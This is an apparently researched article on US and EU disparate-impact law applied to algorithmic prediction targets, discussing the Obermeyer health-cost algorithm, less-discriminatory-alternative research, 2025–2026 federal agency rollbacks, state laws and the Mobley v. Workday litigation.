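- **Justification.** Courts should presume that selection procedures are job related and find employers liable only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". A practice can be "necessary" if it is merely helpful. The office's examples of presumptively job-related practices include aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, the same kinds of requirement that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*.
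- **Alternative.** Plaintiffs must prove that another practice would be equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer should win.

The office also concludes that the EEOC's rules on validation studies are unlawful. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, and says that such demands are costly, invite lawsuits over details and discourage new hiring methods. The requirements do burden employers, especially small ones. But one of the office's examples of excessive detail is a full description of the criterion measures and how the employer observed, recorded and quantified them, and an auditor could hardly judge a target without that information.

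Critics dispute the opinion's authority and reasoning. In a 2026 guide, the National Women's Law Center says that the opinion affects only executive agencies and that employers follow it at their own risk. The center also objects that *Callais* concerned voting, and that Congress responded to *Wards Cove*, another of the office's main authorities, by returning the burden of persuasion to employers.

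Former EEOC officials, including Burrows, published a rebuttal on July 1. According to a law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that does not depend on motive. They also note that no other justice joined Scalia's concurrence. They warn that the opinion would give employers wide latitude to use AI screening tools without checking them against the job's requirements.

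The critics have a strong case under present law. Courts do not have to follow the opinion, and a presumption in the employer's favor is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness. It is less certain how the law will develop. The Supreme Court left the constitutional question open in *Ricci*, and *Callais* suggests that it may be willing to narrow other laws concerned with unequal effects.

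### Would health spending pass?

Title VII does not govern care-management programs, but the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows how much the four standards differ. In the table, the program's goal is assumed to be helping the sickest patients.

| Standard | What the developer would have to show | Would spending pass? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lanning* | The cutoff marks the level of illness that the program requires | No |
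| *Griggs* | Spending has a manifest relationship to illness | Uncertain |
| *Inclusive Communities* | Predicting spending is necessary to achieve a valid interest | Probably, if the court allows the developer wide leeway |
| Justice Department opinion | Predicting spending is a rational way to serve a valid purpose | Yes |

Spending fails as a target under *Lanning* because Black and white patients at the same cutoff were not equally sick. The program was filling limited places rather than setting a minimum qualification, but it still needed a score that ranked equally sick people equally.

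Under *Griggs*, the developer could point to a real relationship between spending and illness. The patients whom Obermeyer and colleagues' total-cost model ranked highest had about 3.5 times their proportionate share of active chronic conditions. That could be enough for a court that required only a relationship, but one that followed *Albemarle* and the EEOC's warning about biased criterion measures would also ask whether spending reflects illness equally well in Black and white patients, and it does not.

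Under the Justice Department's standard, the developer might not have to defend its target. It could argue that poverty and unequal access to care caused the disparity, and that the algorithm only recorded the result. The retraining experiment is the best answer to this argument, because changing only the target nearly doubled the Black share of the high-risk group. Outside factors explain why Black patients cost less, but they got fewer places in the program because the developer chose to predict cost.

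### The input accountability test

Bartlett and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a model's inputs are justified. They base it on *Dothard*, the case about prison guards, in which height stood in for strength. Height depends partly on strength and partly on other things. If those other things make women shorter than equally strong men, a height rule will penalize women who are strong enough for the job. The test isolates that part of height with a regression:

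Height_i = α × Strength_i + ε_i.

Here α describes how height changes with strength, and ε_i is the residual, the part of person i's height that strength does not explain. (In practice the equation also includes a constant.) A second regression then checks whether the residual differs by sex:

ε_i = β₀ + β₁ × Female_i + error.

Height passes if β₁ is not significantly different from zero. Passing does not require equal results, because if women are weaker on average, a fair measure of strength will still select fewer of them.

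The researchers simulated a prison with 800 guards, 256 of them women, and a pool of 1,200 applicants. A minimum height of 5 feet 10 inches rejected 93 percent of the women who applied and 61 percent of the men. Some of this gap reflected a real difference in strength, so they applied the test to the guards. After accounting for strength, women were still about 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet the height rule, so the rule failed. A cutoff based on muscle mass passed because the difference was only about 1 percentage point, which chance could explain.

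When the researchers simulated 2 million guards, muscle mass failed the significance test because of a difference of about 0.1 points. They therefore recommend checking the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance.

The test works only if the target is sound. Suppose the prison records a biased measure of true strength, Strength + μ, where μ is lower for women. The bias then enters the first regression as part of strength, so it does not show up in the residual.

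For health spending, this can reverse the results. Take the earlier example in which care costs $1,000 per unit of need in group A and $800 in group B. Let each group have four patients, with 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of need, and let each unit be one medical condition. If each patient's spending is the same every year, the test gives these results:

| Input | Tested against cost | Tested against need |
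|---|---|---|
| Last year's spending | Passes | Fails |
| Number of conditions | Fails | Passes |

When cost is the target, last year's spending passes the test because it matches this year's cost exactly and so has no residual. The number of conditions fails because, after controlling for cost, patients in group B have about 1.4 more conditions than patients in group A. A developer who followed the test would discard the input that measures need and keep the one that understates need for group B.

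Bartlett and colleagues recognize this weakness and give the health algorithm as an example. They propose testing the target itself by treating it as an input and comparing it with another measure believed to be unbiased. Spending fails this test as a measure of need because Black patients cost less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. In the prison simulation, managers' biased performance scores also failed, because women's scores were about 8.9 points lower than men's after accounting for muscle mass.

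The researchers say the other measure can be noisy, but noise can make a fair target look biased. In their simulation, male guards were 6 points stronger on average than female guards, and muscle mass measured strength with random error. Even a fair performance score would then leave women about 1.3 points behind, because a noisy measure accounts for only part of the real difference in strength. A gap of 8.9 points is too large to explain this way, but an auditor should be cautious about a small one.

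### Can profit be the goal?

Comparing a target with an independent measure can show that the target misses the intended outcome, but the developer may reply that it intended a different one. For example, a health system accused of overlooking sick patients could say that it was trying to save money.

In employment, profit alone probably can't justify a target, because Title VII requires a practice to be related to "the position in question". Selmi argues that an employer can't defend a practice simply by showing that it is best for the business. But costs can matter when they arise from how people do the job. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, that found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon employees would leave. Evolv chose not to use distance because of its possible link to race, but Selmi thinks an employer with a serious turnover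 problem might be able to justify using it.

In lending, Bartlett and colleagues argue that only creditworthiness can justify a disparity. A lender could profit by predicting which borrowers are unlikely to shop around and charging them more, but studies suggest that this raises prices for minority borrowers. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a trial court rejected the argument that "market forces" justified racial differences in loan terms. The rule may be less settled than Bartlett and colleagues suggest, since two of the three decisions they cite come from trial courts.

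If profit were always a valid goal, companies could use another form of the circular defense. They usually choose targets that they expect to make or save money, so they could justify almost any target by showing that it does. But cost can still be a justified target. Medicare's payments to health plans, for example, are meant to cover the cost of care, so predicting cost makes sense there.

A care-management program may also have good reason to save money, but that is a weak defense of using total spending as its target, because the program can save only the costs that better care would prevent. Obermeyer and colleagues' model of avoidable costs identified the patients who incurred them better than the total-cost model did, and it put more Black patients in the high-risk group.

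### Who decides what the goal is?

Sometimes the law sets the goal, as when California's parole statute makes public safety the reason for keeping someone in prison longer. In other cases, a court may hold an organization to the purpose of its own program. New York once awarded merit scholarships based on SAT scores, which put girls at a disadvantage. The scholarships were supposed to reward achievement in high school. In *Sharif v. New York State Education Department* (1989), a federal court found no manifest relationship between the scores and that purpose, so predicting SAT scores more accurately would not have helped the state.

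When no statute or court has defined the goal, Bartlett and colleagues suggest testing companies against their own claims. After a 2015 study found higher car insurance prices in mostly Black neighborhoods, an insurers' association said that rates were "solely based on risk". An auditor could take risk as the goal and check whether the insurers' models predict it or something else, such as willingness to pay.

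The Office of Legal Counsel would give employers "significant latitude" to define their goals, but it rules out racial diversity as a business goal. An auditor also needs to limit which goals count, because otherwise a developer could defend any target by describing the goal to match it. The safest course is to take the goal from the law, or from what the organization told the public before anyone questioned its target.

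## What counts as a less discriminatory target?

An organization that has justified its target can still lose a disparate-impact case if another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparity. Most research on this third step compares models that predict the same target, because they can be ranked by accuracy. That ranking isn't meaningful when the targets differ, so an auditor needs another way to judge whether the alternative serves the purpose well enough.

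### Equally accurate models can have unequal effects

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) starts from a computer science finding called model multiplicity. For almost any prediction problem, developers could build many equally accurate models that make different predictions about particular people. For example, if the best achievable model is wrong about one person in ten, there could be ten such models for a group of ten people, each wrong about a different person.

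The errors can also fall unevenly on groups. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for loans, and five of each would repay. One model wrongly approves two men and wrongly rejects two women, so it approves seven men and three women. Another wrongly approves one applicant and wrongly rejects one in each group, so it approves five men and five women. Both models are right about 16 of the 20 applicants.

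Developers arrive at a model through many small choices, such as which inputs to use and how long to train, and different choices would have led to different models. Black and colleagues argue that developers who never measure disparity while making these choices are very unlikely to end up with the least discriminatory model by luck.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova studied a criminal risk tool and found alternatives within 1 percent of the original's accuracy that had over 10 percent less racial disparity in selection rates. An independent monitor of Upstart, an online lender, found that its lending model had a disparate impact on Black applicants, then identified several alternatives that reduced this impact and performed comparably. Such gains are not guaranteed, because a developer has few errors to redistribute when the original model makes few.

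### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues conclude that organizations should have to make a reasonable search for alternatives before using a model in employment, housing or credit. Their legal argument is that a model is hardly necessary if a modest search would have found an equally accurate one with less disparity. They would therefore make the search part of the defendant's justification at the second step, but still let plaintiffs propose other alternatives at the third.

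They also argue that developers, who already compare candidate models for accuracy, could compare them for disparity with little extra work. A rejected applicant would need the model, its training data and considerable computing power to do the same, and might not know that an algorithm had made the decision.

Some older cases support them. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court held that a practice is necessary only if no acceptable alternative would serve the purpose equally well with less racial impact. Another appeals court took a similar view in *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a case about a ban on beards for delivery drivers. Black men are more likely to have a skin condition that makes shaving difficult, and the employer could easily have allowed a medical exception.

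Other authority weighs against a duty for firms to search for alternatives. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 calls for the complaining party to demonstrate an alternative. In *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court said that Title VII does not oblige an employer to use the hiring method that considers the most minority applicants, although that case was about intentional discrimination. Black and colleagues acknowledge that no court had yet ruled on a duty to search for alternative algorithms. But Laufer and colleagues list several regulators that told firms to search while developing their models, including New Jersey's attorney general in January 2025.

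### What a search can establish

A defendant might say that a disparity was unavoidable because the groups really do differ in the outcome. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. They score a model's usefulness to the firm as

U = TPR − λ × FPR,

where TPR is the share of people with a positive label whom the model selects, FPR is the share of people with a negative label whom it selects, and λ is the weight that the firm gives to wrong selections. A perfect model scores 1. If group 1 has the higher base rate (the share of its members with a positive label), then a model that is at least as useful and has no gap in selection rates exists if, and only if, the original model scores no higher than

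U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with positive and negative labels, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and the lender predicts who will go a year without missing a payment. In group A, 60 people would, and in group B, 40 would. If λ is 1, the threshold is 1 − 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.8. Across both groups, the lender's actual model approves 80 of the 100 people who would pay on time and 20 of the 100 who would not.

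| Model | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Errors | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | 65 | 35 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Perfect prediction | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Equal approval rates | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0.8 |

The lender can't claim that the difference in payment records made a gap inevitable. A model that approved everyone who would pay on time, plus 20 others from group B, would have no gap and make half as many errors as the lender's model. If the lender's model had scored 0.9, an alternative that was at least as useful could make at most 10 errors, so the gap could fall no lower than 10 percentage points.

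This result can rebut the argument that no better model could exist, but it can't show that the lender could have built one, because it assumes that someone who already knows the labels chooses the errors. A real model must predict from the applicants' features.

Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But they showed that a firm with full information about the population could efficiently find a model that comes very close. A firm therefore has little excuse for not looking for a less discriminatory model just because the least discriminatory one is hard to find.

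A plaintiff can't show that a proposed model is a real alternative using past data alone. They could suggest a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless to the lender. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that someone could reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with significantly less disparity. Courts would have to judge whether that expectation is reasonable, partly by asking whether the proposed model is so complex that it may only have memorized the data.

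To test a simple search, the researchers retrained models on random resamples of their data, chose from 100 versions the one with the smallest gap between groups, and measured the gap again on new data. In census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller than average for decision trees and about 1 point smaller for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful. In a much smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no reliable difference.

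Even with the census data, the search picked the random forest that proved least discriminatory on new data only 37 percent of the time. This is a problem for the rule proposed in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, which would make an employer liable only for an alternative it had considered and rejected. Employers that never searched would be safe, while those that searched honestly could be liable because they would often reject a model that later proved less discriminatory.

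### Two targets have no common score

All these results are for a fixed target. Suppose the lender in the example loses money only when a borrower falls six months behind, and 60 people in each group would never fall that far behind. The extra 20 people in group B would miss a payment but then catch up. If the model with equal approval rates approved those 20, it would make 20 errors in predicting missed payments and none in predicting serious default.

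Better predictions of missed payments would push the gap toward 20 percentage points and make it harder to reduce without losing accuracy. Predicting serious default instead would remove the gap, even if the predictions were perfect. Searching among models with the same target is therefore least useful when the model is very accurate and the target causes the gap.

Black and colleagues include how a developer formulates the problem among the choices that could reduce disparity, and they would require a lender to justify its definition of performance. But they limit their proposed duty to algorithms because it is easy to score competing algorithms on the same measure. When models have different targets, the choice of measure in effect determines which model is best. In the hospital data of Obermeyer and colleagues, the total-cost model was best at predicting costs, and the chronic-conditions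 model was best at predicting illness.

An independent measure of the intended outcome can break the tie. Let M be that measure, and let V be the average value of M among the people a model selects. Let D be the gap between the groups' selection rates among people with the same M. If both models fill the same number of places, target b is a less discriminatory alternative to target a when

V_b ≥ V_a − δ and D_b < D_a,

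where δ is the loss of effectiveness that the law will tolerate.

Chronic conditions can serve as M when comparing total cost with avoidable cost, because neither cost model was trained to predict illness. By that measure, avoidable cost was the more effective target, since the patients its model ranked highest had 13.0 percent of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5 percent for total cost. Using chronic conditions to compare either cost model with the model trained to predict them would be less fair, so laboratory results would be a better test for that comparison.

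The second condition compares equally sick people because overall selection rates could mislead. Black patients were already over-represented among those the total-cost model selected, and switching to avoidable cost raised their share further. The usual measure would count this as more disparity, although the change probably brought equally sick patients closer to equal treatment.

### Several plausible targets for one decision

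Sometimes nobody knows which target is best. A lender has to decide how many missed payments count as default, and an employer hiring salespeople could predict their sales or how well they will work with colleagues. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used the synthetic version of the hospital data to measure how much such choices matter.

They trained linear models to predict total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions, then used each model to select the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores. Across the three targets, the selected patients' share of each outcome varied by less than 5 percentage points, but the share of selected patients who were Black varied by more than 10. Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern, as expected, since the data imitate theirs.

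An organization can also combine targets. Allegheny County, for example, has a tool for prioritizing housing help that adds together predictions of jail bookings, inpatient mental health care and frequent emergency room visits. Watson-Daniels and colleagues put their three predictions on a common scale and combined them as

score = α₁ × cost + α₂ × avoidable cost + α₃ × chronic conditions,

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. They searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and the answer was 0.05, 0 and 0.95. The best combination was therefore very close to predicting chronic conditions alone.

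The researchers also measured ambiguity, the share of patients whose selection depends on which reasonable model the hospital uses. Among nearly equally accurate models of one target, ambiguity was just over 1 percent for chronic conditions and slightly over 2 percent for total cost. When they varied the weights on the three targets, it was nearly 5 percent. The comparison is rough because the single-target formula counts only patients whom the original model selects, while the multi-target formula counts everyone. Still, it suggests that a developer who searches only among models of one target will miss many alternatives.

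The choice of target did not affect every patient. When the program had places for 10 percent of patients, more than half of those selected would have been chosen under any weighting. A hospital can defend those selections without deciding which target is best.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues assume that each target is a reasonable basis for the decision, so any weighted average of them is reasonable too. This makes sense for two defensible definitions of default, but less sense when there is evidence that one target understates a group's need, because giving that target any weight keeps some of the bias.

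Choosing weights to maximize one group's share is also different from treating equally needy people equally. In the hospital, moving closer to equal treatment would require selecting more Black patients, but elsewhere the same method could select more people from the group than equal treatment requires. Whether a developer may lawfully choose a target for this reason is a separate question.

### How effective must the alternative be?

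Courts have not settled how close an alternative has to come to the original. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices said that cost and other burdens help determine whether an alternative would be "equally as effective". A majority adopted that view in *Wards Cove*, but Congress then told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. Black and colleagues conclude that an alternative should be comparable to the original but need not match it exactly.

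Lower courts have used both standards. Some have required an equally effective or equally valid alternative, while the court in *Fitzpatrick v. City of Atlanta* (1993) required one that was "comparably as effective". The standard in the EEOC's Guidelines is "substantially equally valid". The Justice Department's 2026 opinion adopts the stricter standard.

A 2021 bulletin from the Federal Housing Finance Agency illustrates the looser standard. If an input to a mortgage model greatly reduces approvals for Black borrowers but only slightly improves predictions of risk, the agency would treat the model without that input as a less discriminatory alternative.

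When comparing targets, the measure of effectiveness can matter more than the strictness of the standard. In the hospital data, predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost reduced the share of costs that the program captured by about 27 percent and increased the share of chronic conditions it captured by about 41 percent. The new target would probably fail even a loose test based on costs, but it would pass the strictest test based on chronic conditions. A court therefore has to decide what the program is for before it can apply either standard.

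### Who pays for a costlier target?

Replacing a proxy target may mean paying for blood tests, measuring employees' output or waiting years for results. Courts give mixed guidance on how much expense and delay a defendant must accept.

The *Lorillard* court held that avoiding the cost of changing a practice can't justify discrimination, and the EEOC reasoned in 1971 that an employer should accept more expense when the impact is larger. In settlements with the finance arms of Honda and Toyota in 2015 and 2016, federal regulators identified alternative policies that would have cost the lenders some interest revenue. But in *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), an appeals court accepted cost-efficiency as a legitimate need when it rejected an alternative way of hiring firefighters.

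The cost argument is weak when the better target is already in the organization's records. The hospital had data on chronic conditions, so switching would have required little more than retraining. The argument is stronger when the new target makes every later decision more expensive. This would have happened at the IRS, but the extra tax recovered would have outweighed the cost.

An organization that can't afford to record the intended outcome for everyone could record it for a random sample. The sample might be too small to train a new model, but it could be large enough to compare the targets already available. Outsiders usually can't do this because they have no access to the patients or employees.

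### Why plaintiffs lose at the third step

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* (2023), King and Wang reported that they could not find a case under Title VII or related laws in which a plaintiff had ultimately won by proving a less discriminatory alternative. They found 40 to 50 in which plaintiffs had tried and failed. They attribute this to most plaintiffs lacking the money, data and expertise to design a selection procedure.

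Many of the cases they describe fit this explanation. In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin* (1985), applicants suggested a multiple-choice test or shorter essay questions, but offered no data to show that either would help. In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles* (1981), an expert testified that Hispanic applicants tended to do better in interviews than in written exams. That was enough to show that interviews would produce less disparity, but the plaintiffs could not show that they would meet the city's need to hire on merit.

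Better evidence might not have changed the outcome of some of the other cases. In *Zamlen v. City of Cleveland* (1990), women who had applied to be firefighters proposed a different scoring system. But the highest-placed woman ranked 334th, and the city hired about 40 people a year, so the court doubted that rescoring would get any woman hired. In *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022), a trial court accepted that another physical test might be less discriminatory, but rejected it partly because the fire department would have to study whether the test suited its work and might spend more on training recruits who later failed.

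The authors work for Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers, but their finding is consistent with the difficulties that Black and colleagues describe. Alternatives can still help plaintiffs. In *Bradley*, an easy alternative helped to defeat the employer's justification, so the court did not need to reach the third step. *NAACP v. North Hudson* (2011), which Black and colleagues also cite, comes closer to being an exception. In that case, an appeals court ruled for the plaintiffs partly because less discriminatory alternatives were available. Other successes may not be visible because the cases settled.

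### Would a duty to search solve the problem?

King and Wang agree with Black and colleagues that employers and developers are better placed to search than plaintiffs. Their agreement is notable because two of Black's co-authors work for Upturn, which campaigns for civil rights in technology. King and Wang suggest telling the training program to consider only algorithms whose selections would include, for example, at least as large a share of women as the current workforce. The requirement would apply while the developer builds the model, not to later hiring results.

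Requiring developers to search for less discriminatory alternatives would overcome plaintiffs' lack of data and expertise when the alternatives share a target. The Upstart monitor's work shows that someone with access to the model can find such alternatives. But courts would be no less willing to defer to employers about cost, as the court did in *Erdman*.

It could also make a bad target easier to defend. A developer of care-management software could train 100 models to predict cost, choose the one with the least disparity and carefully document the search. The developer would then have better evidence of reasonable effort than before, even though every model it considered had the same flawed target.

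To cover targets, the duty would have to require developers to consider what else the model could predict and to collect an independent measure for comparing the options. Developers have little reason to collect one voluntarily, because it might show that their current target is biased.

If nobody has collected such a measure, the outcome is likely to depend on who has the burden of proof. If the second step requires evidence for the target itself, the developer should lose there, because it can't show that its target serves the purpose. A plaintiff who reaches the third step loses, because they can't show that another target would be as effective.

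## Where is the test in force, and has it reached an AI target?

As of December 2026, the three-step test still governs employment and housing cases, but most of the federal agencies that used to enforce it no longer do. People can still sue under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, and several states have strengthened their own versions of the test. Few AI disputes have concerned a model's target, and no American court appears to have ruled on whether such a target was justified.

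### How far federal agencies have withdrawn

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, and other agencies have followed. An executive order can't amend a statute, so its effect on each law depends on who else can enforce that law.

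The order has mattered most for programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals, public schools and police departments. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids these programs from discriminating by race, color or national origin. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. That left each agency to address unequal effects through regulations it wrote and enforced for the programs it funded.

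The Justice Department repealed its Title VI disparate-impact regulation in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July, the Education Department decided that it would no longer fault a school's policy just because some groups of students fare worse under it, and would object only to deliberate discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Once an agency repeals its regulation, nobody can use Title VI to challenge an AI system's prediction target in the programs that agency funds solely because the results are unequal.

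In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977, the regulation had stated that Congress intended the "effects test" from *Griggs* and *Albemarle* to apply to judgments of creditworthiness. The new version took effect on July 21, 2026. It states that the Act does not provide for that test, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

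The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics", but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm a group. A lender could be liable if it chose its prediction target for that purpose, but not if it predicted missed payments because it happened to have the records, however unequal the results. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

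The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026. The commission's reasons, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, were that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

The EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close charges that rested only on disparate impact, but it has been slower to change its regulations. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the agency has split its rescission of the Uniform Guidelines into two rules. The first rule would remove the instructions on how to validate a test, and the agency projected a final version in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The second would end the duty to keep validation documents and records of selection by race, sex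 and ethnicity, and it still had to go through public comment. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final version of either by early December. Even once final, the first rule "would not impact other agencies' interpretation" of the Guidelines.

On July 21, 2026, the EEOC also voted to propose abolishing the EEO-1, an annual report in which private employers with at least 100 workers give the sex, race and national origin of their staff in each job category. The agency set an August 24 deadline for public comments, according to *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion article opposing the change. Employers must still report until the agency publishes a final rule.

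In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants' arrest and conviction records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The guidance had warned employers that an arrest does not establish that a person committed a crime, which is also the main objection to training a model to predict rearrest.

### What private plaintiffs can still use

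The agencies' retreat has left different gaps in different fields.

| Field | Position of federal agencies | Can individuals sue over unequal effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | EEOC has stopped pursuing these claims | Yes, under Title VII |
| Housing and mortgages | Housing department has proposed repealing its rule | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Other credit | CFPB denies that the Act covers them | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading, or under state law |
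| Federally funded programs | Several departments have repealed their rules | Not under Title VI |

In employment, Title VII itself sets out both the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defense, so an agency can't repeal either. If the Guidelines were rescinded, employers would lose the standard way to defend a test as valid, and plaintiffs would lose the clearest official statement that an employer must look for bias in its criterion measure. According to National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts would still treat the Guidelines' principles as persuasive. *Albemarle*, which predates the Guidelines, would remain binding.

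The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed on January 14, 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but does not appear to have issued a final rule. A repeal would leave private claims in place because the Supreme Court based its *Inclusive Communities* decision on the Fair Housing Act itself. The Act also covers mortgages and home equity loans, so it fills part of the gap that the CFPB left. It does not cover credit cards, car loans or most personal loans.

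The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the CFPB's rule. It argues that the rule contradicts the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it. It also argues that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and did not adequately answer them. More than 60,000 comments arrived in that time, and NCLC says the final rule is substantially unchanged from the proposal.

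Borrowers can also ask a court to disregard the CFPB's reading. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, though they may still find it persuasive. Courts tend to give more weight to views that an agency has held consistently, and the CFPB has reversed a position that regulators held for almost 50 years. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, so borrowers can't be sure of winning.

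Health care has its own rule on "patient care decision support tools", which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. It requires hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This requirement took effect in May 2025. It is unclear whether the current administration will enforce or keep it.

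The rule is poorly suited to label-choice bias because the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs. A hospital would have had to identify the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it used age and sex, but might not have to identify a similar tool that used only diagnoses and past bills. The rule's general ban on discriminating through such tools applies regardless of inputs, but enforcing it against a neutral target would probably require the disparate-impact reasoning that federal agencies are abandoning.

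### States that keep or extend the test

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care remain enforceable, according to Smith's (2026) *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. NCLC says that California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong credit discrimination laws, and that Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

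New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations under its Law Against Discrimination in December 2025. They cover employment, housing, lending and other fields, and directly address automated decision tools. They are among the closest things an auditor has to a current official text that applies the test to algorithms across several fields.

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of such testing, relevant to a claim or a defense. They also require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, including data used to develop or customize a system for a particular employer. This requirement could preserve the labels a model learned from, which a plaintiff would need to challenge the model's target.

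Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed and later amended it, so the state's current requirements may differ from the original duty. Texas's 2025 AI law, by contrast, prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

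### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The European Union equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives apply similar wording to sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, though they cover different areas of life.

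This proportionality test combines the second and third steps of the American test. A practice is hardly necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so the defendant has to address alternatives as part of its justification. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the defendant. Black and colleagues want American courts to treat the search for alternative algorithms in much the same way.

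The requirement that the means be appropriate could also apply to what an AI system is trained to predict. A health system would then have to explain why predicting spending is an appropriate way to find sick patients if spending understates illness in one ethnic group.

European equality bodies have applied the idea to the delivery of job adverts. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights found that Facebook's system for delivering them discriminated indirectly by sex, and recommended that Meta correct this. The Dutch equality body had reached a similar conclusion earlier that year. These bodies are not courts, and the French finding was based on who saw the adverts, so it did not show whether the discrimination was caused by what the system was trained to predict.

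### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which began in 2023, could do more than any other American case to shape the law on AI hiring tools. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications, including a feature called Candidate Skills Match that rates how well an applicant's skills fit a role. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools since 2017 and has not been hired for any of them. One company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 in the morning, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The court thought rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that software had made the decision.

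The table lists the main rulings. Several of the recent ones also appear in the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

| Date | Ruling | Bearing on the target |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it | The complaint did not identify a specific discriminatory use of the tools |
| July 2024 | Let claims proceed against Workday as an agent of employers | Mobley alleged biased training data, but the court did not have to decide whether this was true |
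| May 2025 | Preliminarily certified a nationwide group for the age claim | Training on different employers' workforces did not prevent a collective case |
| March 2026 | Held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age | None |
| May 2026 | Kept Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data from the plaintiffs | Evidence of the disparity became harder to get |
| June 2026 | Allowed claims under California law and a claim about proxies for disability | The disability claim concerns inputs |
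| July 2026 | Refused an immediate appeal of the March ruling | None |

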